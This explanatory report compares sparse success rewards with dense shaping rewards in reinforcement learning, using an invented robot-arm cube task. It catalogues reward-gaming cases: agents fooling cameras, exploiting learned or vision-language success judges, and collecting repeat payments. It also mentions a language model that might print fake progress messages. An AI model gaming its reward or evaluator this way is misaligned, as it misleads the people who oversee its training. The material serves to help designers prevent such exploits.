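# Sparse success rewards and small dense rewards for training skills by reinforcement learning

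## Sparse and dense rewards, and the example used throughout

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. To teach an agent a skill, someone must decide which events earn a reward. The simplest choice is to give a single reward when the agent completes the task. But an agent that starts by acting more or less at random may never complete the task, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to give smaller rewards along the way, for instance for getting nearer to the goal. The agent may then learn to collect these smaller rewards without completing the task.

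This choice matters more than published research suggests. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most studies use benchmarks with a ready-made reward, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds. According to *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), most practical algorithms solve hard tasks only after extensive work on the reward.

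### Policies, returns and advantages

An episode is one attempt at the task, divided into timesteps. On each timestep the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes one action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems this is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in the current state, and training adjusts the network's weights. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete response.

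The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later rewards weighted down. If the episode ends on timestep T and the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, the return from the start is

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every timestep of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first timestep, 0.61 on the 50th and 0.14 on the 200th, so an agent gets a higher return by finishing early. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's weight. Yang and colleagues give this as the common setting for language models, whose episodes have a limited length. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

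To improve, the agent needs a standard of comparison, and the advantage supplies one. It is the return the agent can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state, minus the return it can expect from that state on average, given the actions its policy would take there:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the first expectation and V the second. Suppose that from a certain position a robot's attempts return 0.20 on average, and that one movement leads to 0.35. The advantage of that movement is 0.15, and the training update makes the movement more likely by an amount proportional to 0.15. A negative advantage makes an action less likely. Some methods work out a single advantage for a whole attempt instead of one for each action, but the arithmetic has the same consequence in both cases: if every attempt returns exactly zero, the expected return is zero as well, every advantage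 is zero, and the update has nothing to work with.

### Paying for success and paying along the way

A sparse success reward, written R, is a reward that the agent receives only when it completes the task. The university lecture *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Language models are typically rewarded this way too, with 0 for every token until the response is complete and then a score, such as 1 for a correct final answer.

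The designer of such a reward does not have to know how to perform the task. Roy points out that being able to rate solutions is enough, and that the agent can therefore become better at the task than any person. The drawback is the delay between a decision and feedback on whether it was good. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measures this delay by the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions an agent must make before it experiences accurate feedback. If a backgammon program is rewarded only for winning, many moves separate an early decision from its result. The number of positions the program might reach in between can grow exponentially with the delay, and so can the number of games it needs to reliably estimate the value of the early move.

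A dense term is an added reward that the agent receives at many or all timesteps. In the chess lecture, Abel and Herrmann add "breadcrumbs" of 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. A program that loses every game can then still learn that some losing games contain better moves than others. But these rewards can also make a draw worth more than a win. Ignoring discounting, a program that takes all eight pawns, both bishops and the queen and then draws collects 1.7, while a program that takes one pawn and wins collects 1.1. Abel and Herrmann warn that breadcrumbs can change which behaviour is optimal.

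With both kinds of payment in place, the reward on each timestep is

r = R·(success) + c·d

The bracket equals 1 on the timestep when the agent completes the task and 0 on every other timestep. The dense term d is multiplied by a coefficient c and added to the success reward. Research papers often write the sum more generally. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues), for example, uses R′ = R + F, where F is any added reward. Splitting F into c and d is useful in design because what to reward and how much to reward it are separate decisions, and a designer can get one right and the other wrong.

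### Where the word "shaping" comes from

Reward shaping means speeding up learning by adding rewards to those that define a task. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) describes the technique as inspired by animal training. The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning. Skinner wrote about the underlying method in 1938, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he didn't shape an animal's response by hand until 1943.

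The standard example is a hungry rat learning to press a bar. In the textbook account, Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, the trainer first gives the rat food whenever it approaches the bar. Once the rat approaches regularly, it gets food only for moving close to the bar, then only for moving closer still, and finally only for touching it. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Shaping*, apply the same procedure to a dog learning to fetch slippers from a closet. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, and by the last stage rewards it only for bringing the slippers back.

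Reinforcement learning kept the rewards for progress but, in its basic form, dropped the moving standard, so the rule for giving them stays the same throughout training. As Laud describes the technique, the shaping reward is added to the task's own reward after every transition from one state to the next, and the learning algorithm treats the result as if it were a separate problem. An animal trainer soon stops feeding a rat for walking up to the bar, but an agent with a fixed dense term can keep collecting reward for the early steps of a task long after it has mastered them. Parr remarks that constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with robots. A designer who leaves the dense term fixed therefore needs one that still gives the right incentive to a skilled agent.

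### The cube and the shelf

The example used throughout this report is an invented task in which a simulated robot arm must pick up a cube and put it on a shelf. Each episode lasts at most 200 timesteps and ends as soon as the cube rests on the shelf.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | largest number of timesteps in an episode | 200 |
| γ | discount factor | 0.99 |
| R | success reward | 1 |
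| d | dense term: closeness of the cube to the shelf | 0 at the start, 1 at the shelf |
| c | coefficient of the dense term | for the designer to choose |

Closeness, d, is the fraction of the original distance that the cube has covered, with 0 as its lowest value. If the cube starts 80 centimetres from the shelf and is now 20 centimetres away, d is 0.75. High closeness doesn't guarantee success, because the gripper can hold the cube right up against the shelf, with d almost 1, and never let go.

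When c = 0, the arm receives only the sparse reward. Placing the cube on the 50th timestep returns 0.61, placing it on the 200th returns 0.14, and every failure returns 0. An attempt that drops the cube a centimetre short of the shelf therefore returns the same as one in which the arm never touches it. To get any reward, an untrained arm has to reach the cube, grip it, lift it, carry it and release it in the right place, all by luck and within a single episode, which may never happen.

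When c is positive, partial progress increases the return. Suppose c is 0.01 and a clumsy first movement knocks the cube a tenth of the way to the shelf, and the cube then stays put for the rest of the episode. The attempt returns about 0.09, which is more than an attempt that leaves the cube alone, so the movement has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. The return from a competent attempt also rises. If the arm carries the cube to the shelf at a steady pace and places it on the 50th timestep, the dense term adds 18.5 × c, bringing the total to about 0.80 at c = 0.01.

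Success ends the episode, so the arm stops receiving the reward for closeness. If c is too large, the arm can collect more reward by holding the cube just short of the shelf until time runs out than by putting it down. Other kinds of dense reward let the agent move in a loop and collect reward on each lap. The designer can calculate how large c can be before holding the cube yields as much reward as placing it, but a value below that limit may still be too small to teach the arm anything.

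### What earns the most and what training finds

The complaint that a reward "doesn't work" can be about either the optimal policy or the policy that a particular training run reaches. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and it depends only on the reward, the discount factor and the physics of the task. The policy that a run reaches also depends on the initial policy, how it explores, which algorithm updates it and the number of training episodes.

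With c = 0, the optimal policy places the cube as quickly and reliably as the arm can. Training may not find this policy, though, because until the arm first succeeds, its rewards don't favor any movement over another. Raising c can make learning easier, but it can also make the optimal policy worse at placing the cube.

Roy similarly distinguishes exploration from alignment. Exploration is the problem of finding good behaviour when the number of possibilities often grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Alignment is the problem that a reward usually fails to capture everything its designer values. A good reward has to let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the intended behaviour, but Roy thinks these aims often conflict. Laud's definition of successful shaping includes both aims, since the altered task must be easier to learn and have the same optimal policy as the original.

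In an experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward on arrival and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. One version of the agent also earned a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, in results averaged over 50 runs, this version got worse at reaching the corner because it learned to go back and forth and keep collecting the added reward. The reward had this flaw from the first episode, but the agent had not yet learned to exploit it.

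A wrong optimum does less harm in some tasks. The same researchers trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and added a reward of 0.1 for each push towards the side on which the pole was leaning. Holding the pole perfectly upright, an ideal result in the original task, would have earned none of this added reward and was therefore no longer optimal. The agent still did better, relative to the alternatives, than the one on the grid. It could keep earning the added reward only while the pole stayed up, so the reward largely encouraged the behaviour the task required.

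Conversely, a dense term can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still hinder training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of dense terms that don't change the optimal policy. Parr notes that a badly chosen member of that family can slow learning and lead the agent to explore useless places. The proof doesn't cover training time, and *Unpacking Reward Shaping* found relatively little formal work on how the choice of shaping reduces the amount of experience an agent needs.

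This limits what the designer of the cube task can conclude from a training run. The success reward may be right even if the arm still fails after a million episodes with c = 0. If the arm places the cube under a large c, the reward may still be flawed, because with further training the arm may discover that holding on to the cube earns more reward.

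## Deciding whether the success reward needs help

A designer should check whether the task needs a dense term before designing one. Every failure under a sparse reward returns 0, so a series of failures contains no information about what to change. Learning therefore depends on how soon the agent first succeeds and how often it succeeds after that.

### How long a first success takes

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

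1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the untrained arm must reach the cube, grip it, carry it to the shelf and release it in the right place, with a one in ten chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, so there is about a 90% chance that it never succeeds in 1,000 attempts and learns nothing from them. An arm that succeeds once in 20 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, and on average does so 50 times.

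The first arm needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and the second needs 59. If each attempt on a real robot takes a minute, that is about 500 hours for the first arm and one hour for the second.

Many current methods learn by comparing attempts, so one success is rarely enough. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. The algorithm makes a group of attempts at the same scenario, then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage before the division is 0.875, and each failure's is −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and continue sampling until they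 have a full batch of mixed groups. A policy that succeeds once in 20 attempts produces a mixed group of eight about a third of the time. At one success in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 is mixed, so each usable group takes about 10,000 attempts.

### Measuring the starting policy

The first step is therefore to measure the starting policy's success rate by running it from the task's real starting positions before any training. Even if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a policy with that rate fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. More generally, zero successes in n attempts is good evidence only against rates above about 3/n.

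The test should also use the same randomness as training. In the paper's earlier version, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), the robot samples its actions at random during training but always takes the most likely action in tests. A policy that never succeeds when it takes the most likely actions may sometimes succeed when it samples them.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the starting success rate matters. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements). They prepared versions that had imitated 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task for five simulated tasks. They then trained each version on 1,000 scenarios with the success reward alone and tested it on 100 others. The table gives success rates before and after training with this reward.

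| Task | After 100 demonstrations | After 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place one object to the left of another | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place one object to the right of another | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Place a phone on a stand | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |
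| Average | 7.3% → 25.4% | 28.2% → 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the model started at 0% success on every task and stayed there. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings negligible gains when the starting rate is below about 5%. Only the bottle task after 100 demonstrations falls between 0 and 5% in this experiment, so the 5% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. The starting rate alone doesn't determine the gain. After 100 demonstrations, the phone task had the highest starting rate of the five tasks but the second-smallest gain.

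Language models show the same pattern. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods. All four failed when the starting model never solved the problem, but worked when it succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Two of the methods estimate the value of each intermediate step by continuing from it and checking the final answer, so if no continuation succeeds, every step has an estimated value of zero.

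### The case for leaving the reward sparse

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. One argument for this advice is that the agent may find a better method than the designer had in mind. In the can-and-pot task, every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, moving it and setting it down. After training on the success reward, the robot pushed the can into place without grasping it. Li and colleagues attribute this to both methods earning the same reward. A dense term for gripping the can would have favoured the demonstrated method.

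This freedom is useful only if the designer would accept any method that passes the success test. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to push a package gently to a target. With some of the rewards they tested, it learned to throw the package there. Throwing passed the benchmark's success test because the test checked only the outcome.

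The other argument for sparse rewards is that adding more terms takes work and creates risk. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated reward terms against one another. The agent might also maximize any added term at the expense of the task. A success label applies to almost any task without redesign. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) and *PF-RL* (2026) both define the goal of training a pretrained robot policy as maximizing a reward that is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

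*π∗0.6* (2025) also derives its reward from a single success label per episode, but includes the time taken. The reward is −1 at each timestep before the last, 0 at a successful final step, and a large negative constant at a failed one. The return from a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of timesteps before completion. Although the robot receives a penalty at every timestep before the last, the penalty is the same whichever movement it makes, so it encourages the robot to finish quickly without favouring any particular method.

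### The case for adding dense terms

Supporters of dense terms start from the amount of experience that exploration requires. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* points out that even the best general-purpose exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. This is impractical in a large task, so the method needs the designer's knowledge of where to look. Long tasks make the problem worse because the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage. If the cube task had two more stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of completion, the arm's success rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

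A success reward also makes poor use of failed attempts. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that outcome rewards provide too little to learn from, and that hand-written progress rewards need costly demonstrations and engineering for each task. It instead uses the successful attempts in a batch to calculate progress rewards for the failed ones, so the policy must still succeed sometimes.

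Dense rewards can be attractive even when success isn't rare. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a single model both to choose the robot's actions and to estimate progress from pairs of camera images, and used the estimates as a dense reward. On four real-robot tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. A policy with a 30% success rate would succeed about 60 times in 200 episodes, so a sparse reward would also have given it some information to learn from. The reason to use a dense reward here is to learn faster on expensive hardware, but the before-and-after success rates don't show how much of the gain a success reward alone would have produced.

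Lee and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards directly by training policies in simulation on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, with three random seeds per task and 50 million timesteps per run. The sparse reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's developers had written the dense rewards by hand, and these typically combine distance-based terms with a success bonus. The average success rate was 0.17 with the sparse rewards and 0.74 with the dense ones.

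This is strong evidence that untrained policies often need help, even with long training. Fifty million timesteps would cover 250,000 full-length attempts at the cube task. An arm that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would succeed only about 25 times in that many. The result doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' experiments, where sparse rewards worked for policies that had already learned from demonstrations. The tasks and algorithms also differ, so comparing the two papers can't isolate the effect of the starting policy.

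Dense terms don't guarantee success. Lee and colleagues report that human-designed rewards achieved an average success of only 0.08 on four longer HumanoidBench tasks, in which a simulated humanoid moves objects with its whole body. They also describe a basketball task in which dense rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket.

### When shaping provably saves experience

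*Unpacking Reward Shaping* identifies the kind of task in which the designer's hints save the most experience. Its algorithm builds on an existing method that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. The designer supplies U(s), a rough estimate of the best return available from each state s. If V∗(s) is the true value, the estimate must satisfy

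V∗(s) ≤ β·U(s)

for some factor β of at least 1. The algorithm scales the exploration bonus by U and caps its own estimate of a state's value at β·U(s).

The cap accounts for most of the reduction in exploration. If even the capped, optimistic value of turning right is lower than the true value of turning left, the agent stops turning right after a limited number of tries and never again visits the states it can reach only that way. The paper proves an upper bound on the agent's regret, which is the total return it loses during learning compared with an ideal agent. The main term of the bound depends on the number of states that remain after such states are excluded, which may be far smaller than the total number.

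Tests in small mazes, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, are consistent with this account. In one maze, the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left, and the hints let it ignore most of the right-hand side. The hints helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in mazes with only a few paths to the goal. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) informally states the same principle, that shaping helps more when the agent is more likely to waste time in pointless areas.

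The proof applies less directly to an ordinary dense term, because this algorithm uses its hints to change the exploration bonus and the value estimates and never adds them to the reward. In the maze tests, the researchers also made the hints by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't have.

The principle is still useful for judging a proposed term. In the cube task, a term for closeness to the shelf rewards carrying the cube towards the shelf more than carrying it away. But closeness stays at 0 until the cube moves, so the term doesn't help the arm reach the cube.

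### Making success less rare without changing the reward

The designer can also raise the success rate without changing the reward. This avoids the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour, although each method has its own requirements.

**Demonstrations** require a person or program that can already do the task, at least sometimes. The policy first learns to imitate the recorded attempts, and reinforcement learning starts from that policy. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the starting policy had imitated a small set of demonstrations from motion-planning software, so no person had to steer the robot.

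A few demonstrations may be enough. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, Li and colleagues gave their model one demonstration per task, and it succeeded 17.3% of the time. Training on the success reward raised this to 91.7%, higher than the 86.5% the model reached by imitating all 500 available demonstrations without reinforcement learning. A policy trained on similar demonstrations tends to repeat the same few solutions, so Li and colleagues made theirs sample its actions more randomly.

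**Easier starting states** require a way to place the agent partway through the task, which is simple in most simulators but takes a lot of work on a real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train a simulated arm to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. Training worked after they started half of the episodes from a single recorded state in which the arm already held the box.

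The same change would help greatly with the cube task. An arm that starts with the cube in its gripper has only two stages left, so its chance of success is 1 in 100. If 500 of 1,000 attempts start this way, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to over 99%. The other half should start from the beginning, because the arm must still learn to reach and grip the cube. Once it can reliably place a cube it already holds, gripping the cube leads to a reward, so a full attempt succeeds about once in 100 tries instead of once in 10,000.

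**A curriculum** starts with easier versions of the task and makes them harder as the agent improves. The designer must be able to adjust the task's difficulty and needs a rule for when to move on, and the curriculum must end with the real task. The designer of the cube task could start with the shelf a few centimetres away. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that their arm could learn without the special starting state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. *VLA-RL* (2025) used a curriculum to train a pretrained robot policy and found that rewards levelled off for a time when the tasks got harder, then rose again. It also used a learned dense reward, so its results don't separate the curriculum's effect from that of the dense reward.

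**Hindsight relabelling** uses failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. Suppose the arm was meant to put the cube on the shelf but dropped it on the table 30 centimetres away. The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once as a failure with the original goal and once as a success with the spot where the cube landed as the goal. The arm learns to put a cube at that spot, and over many attempts that end at different spots, it can generalize to the shelf.

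Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced relabelling with a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a row of bits matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never find the right one. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved up to 50. Later work such as *GCHR* (2025) builds on the same idea.

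Relabelling needs a policy that takes the goal as an input and a way to work out which goal a given state satisfies. It also needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, because the arm was aiming for the shelf when it dropped the cube. Finally, the failures must differ from one another. If the arm never touches the cube, the only goal it achieves is to leave the cube where it was. This fits the experience of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who needed the easier starting state as well as relabelling to train the arm to pick up the box.

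In some experiments, relabelling worked better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones, so having relabelling methods available is a reason to try the sparse reward first.

### A decision procedure

1. Run the starting policy from the real starting positions, with the randomness it will have in training, and count its successes. If 300 attempts produce none, the rate is probably below 1%.
2. Multiply the success rate by the number of attempts the budget allows. As a rough guide, if the rate is above 5% and the product is in the hundreds, train with c = 0.
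3. If success is rarer than that, use whichever of demonstrations, easier starts, a curriculum or relabelling the task permits. Then measure the success rate again from the real starting positions.
4. If success is still too rare, or each attempt costs too much for slow learning to be affordable, add a dense term. Check first that the starting policy's attempts earn different amounts from it, because a term that pays every attempt the same teaches the agent nothing.
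5. Run training with c = 0 for comparison where the budget allows, and compare the two policies by how often they complete the task, since their returns include different rewards.

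## Writing a success reward that is hard to game

A sparse reward reinforces any behaviour that passes its success test, including behaviour that no designer would call a success. The designer also uses success rates from the same test to decide whether the task needs a dense term, so a loose test can make an untrained arm look more capable than it is.

If the test in the cube task checked only that the cube was at shelf height, the arm could pass by holding the cube in the air half a metre from the shelf. A stricter test has several conditions, each of which prevents a different exploit.

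| Part of the test | Exploit it closes |
|---|---|
| The cube touches the top of the shelf | Holding the cube in the air at shelf height |
| The gripper doesn't touch the cube | Pressing the cube onto the shelf and never letting go |
| Both conditions hold for 10 timesteps in a row | Bouncing the cube off the shelf, or leaving it where it will fall |
| The test reads positions from the simulator | Blocking or misleading a camera |
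| No other object has fallen over | Sweeping things off the shelf to make room |
| The reward comes once per episode | Removing the cube and putting it back for another payment |

### Testing the outcome, not a sign of it

Designers often test for something that usually accompanies success because it is easier to measure. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with a partial reward of 0.25 for grasping the first brick. The researchers counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the test measured the height of the wrong point on the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point, and collected the reward without grasping the brick.

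DeepMind (2020) retold the case in a blog post on specification gaming, its term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but not the intent. The post says the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, Krakovna's *Specification gaming*, one of the authors corrected this, explaining that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 centimetres, so the arm had no incentive to do anything harder than flip the brick. The post also sketches a fuller test for stacking, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. It warns that designers can easily miss one of these criteria.

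For the cube, contact with the shelf and release by the gripper measure the outcome much more directly than height does. Requiring both to hold for 10 timesteps rules out a cube that touches the shelf and then falls off.

The waiting period also protects against random errors. If the sensor used in the test gives a false positive on 2% of timesteps, the chance of at least one in a 200-timestep episode is 98%, but the chance of three in a row is about 0.2%. This protection disappears if the errors aren't random, because a pose that causes one false positive will keep causing them for as long as the arm stays still. Waiting also delays the reward slightly. If the arm places the cube on the 50th timestep, the reward arrives on the 59th and the return is 0.56 instead of 0.61.

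### Reading the true state

Every test depends on evidence, and the agent may be able to change the evidence without changing the outcome. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Its reward came from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

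In a simulator, the designer can compute the reward from the object positions that the program stores instead of from camera images. The policy can still work from camera images, because only the reward uses these positions, and only during training.

A real robot has no such record, but its designer can have it collect better evidence of success. *QT-Opt* (2018) trained robot arms to grasp objects from a bin. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the camera took a picture. The arm then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took another. If the pictures differed by more than a threshold, the attempt counted as a successful grasp and earned a reward of 1. This test was also sometimes wrong, and when the researchers examined 28 apparent failures by a model with a 96% success rate, 3 were real grasps.

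Programs written by a language model can also give false evidence of progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gave partial credit when a program printed messages such as "loaded data". The researchers had a separate copy of the model insert the print statements, because the model in training could otherwise have learned to print the messages without loading any data.

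### Learned tests of success

Many real tasks have no simple measurement of success, so designers train a classifier to recognize it in camera images. *PAKT* (2026), for example, uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module. The reward is 1 when the classifier's estimated probability of success is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains how a policy can exploit such a classifier. The classifier learns from a limited set of successes and failures, and the policy later reaches states unlike any of them. If the classifier labels one of these states a success, training makes the policy return to it. According to the paper, preventing this in advance would require examples of failure from the entire range of possible states. In the paper's own method, a person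 instead labels a modest number of states during training.

Other projects add failures to the classifier's training data. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the robot and pressed a button to mark each success. For some tasks, the researchers also recorded more of the kinds of image the classifier got wrong. *SERL* (2024) describes an automatic version that adds every state the policy visits to the training data as a failure and updates the classifier after each iteration. Nobody has to label these states by hand, but as the policy improves, more of the states marked as failures are actually successes.

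Some researchers use a general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of a classifier to judge whether the robot has succeeded. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy this way on a simulated assembly task. The reward from the model rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. On such tasks the model often classified an attempt as successful as soon as the robot picked up the object. *SOLE-R1* (2026) likewise found that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, training failed mainly because policies learned to raise the model's estimate of progress without solving the task. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a model designed for robotics gave the top score of 5 to a robot that was holding a toy above a towel and had not clearly put it down.

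Designers can make these tests stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that its model classified too many attempts as successes when asked for a yes or no, and therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures counted as successes.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead searched for a better-worded instruction, using a few demonstrations that a person had labelled. They scored each wording by

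share of failures recognized + 0.01 × share of successes recognized

The small weight makes avoiding false successes the priority. But a wording that always produces "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search had found such a wording, it rarely found a better one. The researchers therefore ran the search several times and kept the best result.

It can be worth missing some successes to avoid rewarding failures. A test that misses a tenth of successes at random lowers the return from every successful method by a tenth, so the best method stays the best. But if a test passes one kind of failure, the agent can learn to repeat that failure on every attempt and be rewarded for it. Missed successes do more harm when they follow a pattern. For instance, the *QT-Opt* test could overlook small objects, and then the arm would get no reward for learning to pick them up.

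### Checking a learned test before training

Even a classifier with good overall accuracy can reward the wrong behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. At the start, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening another drawer in 14.1%. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was completed, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, within the margin of error. In one version of a stacking task, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. Training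 on the true outcome eliminated this failure.

The success rate was rising, so watching it would not have revealed the problem. Robometer also separated successes from failures well overall, since most failures made little progress and scored low, but it barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes departures from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt by an amount proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if

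average reward for that outcome > average reward for all attempts

In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61, while the average across all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so both became more common.

A designer can apply this rule before training by reusing the attempts that measured the starting success rate. Someone has to label the different kinds of failure, and the learned test has to score each attempt. Any kind of failure that scores above the average for all attempts is likely to become more common. In the stacking task, where the robot was in effect choosing between two cubes, failures had to be compared with correct stacks instead. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, although they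 made two of the predictions after training. The check also can't detect a kind of failure that the starting policy never produces, and training can create new kinds.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and wrong-drawer failures no longer increased noticeably. Designers who can write a test based on the simulator's positions don't need this fix, but it saves them from writing such a test for every task.

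### Side conditions

If the success test checks only the outcome, a robot can pass it by any method that reaches that outcome. The humanoid in Lee and colleagues' experiments, for example, passed by throwing a package it was meant to push gently. In the cube task, limiting the cube's speed as it reaches the shelf would rule out throwing. Requiring every other object to be upright would stop the arm from knocking over a cup to make room.

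Conditions that are too strict reject real successes. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever an object that the instruction didn't name had moved. This failed in the drawer task because robots that opened the right drawer often nudged the others too. "No other object has fallen over" is therefore a safer condition than "no other object has moved". If the condition needs a numerical limit on movement, the designer can measure how far other objects move in successful demonstrations and set the limit above that.

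Each condition also makes success rarer. If half of the untrained arm's lucky placements knock something over, its success rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The designer should measure the starting rate again with the finished test. If it is now too low, the designer could give part of the reward, say 0.5, for a placement that knocks something over, so that the arm still learns from it but gets more reward for knocking nothing over. Penalizing every fallen object, even in failed attempts, would be riskier, because an arm that almost never succeeds might then get the most reward by keeping still.

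### Paying only once

Suppose the episode continues after a success, and the arm receives R = 1 each time the cube comes to rest on the shelf. If the arm places the cube on the 50th timestep and leaves it there, the return is 0.61. If it then removes the cube and puts it back every 10 timesteps, it collects 16 payments, and the return is

0.99⁴⁹ + 0.99⁵⁹ + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 5.1

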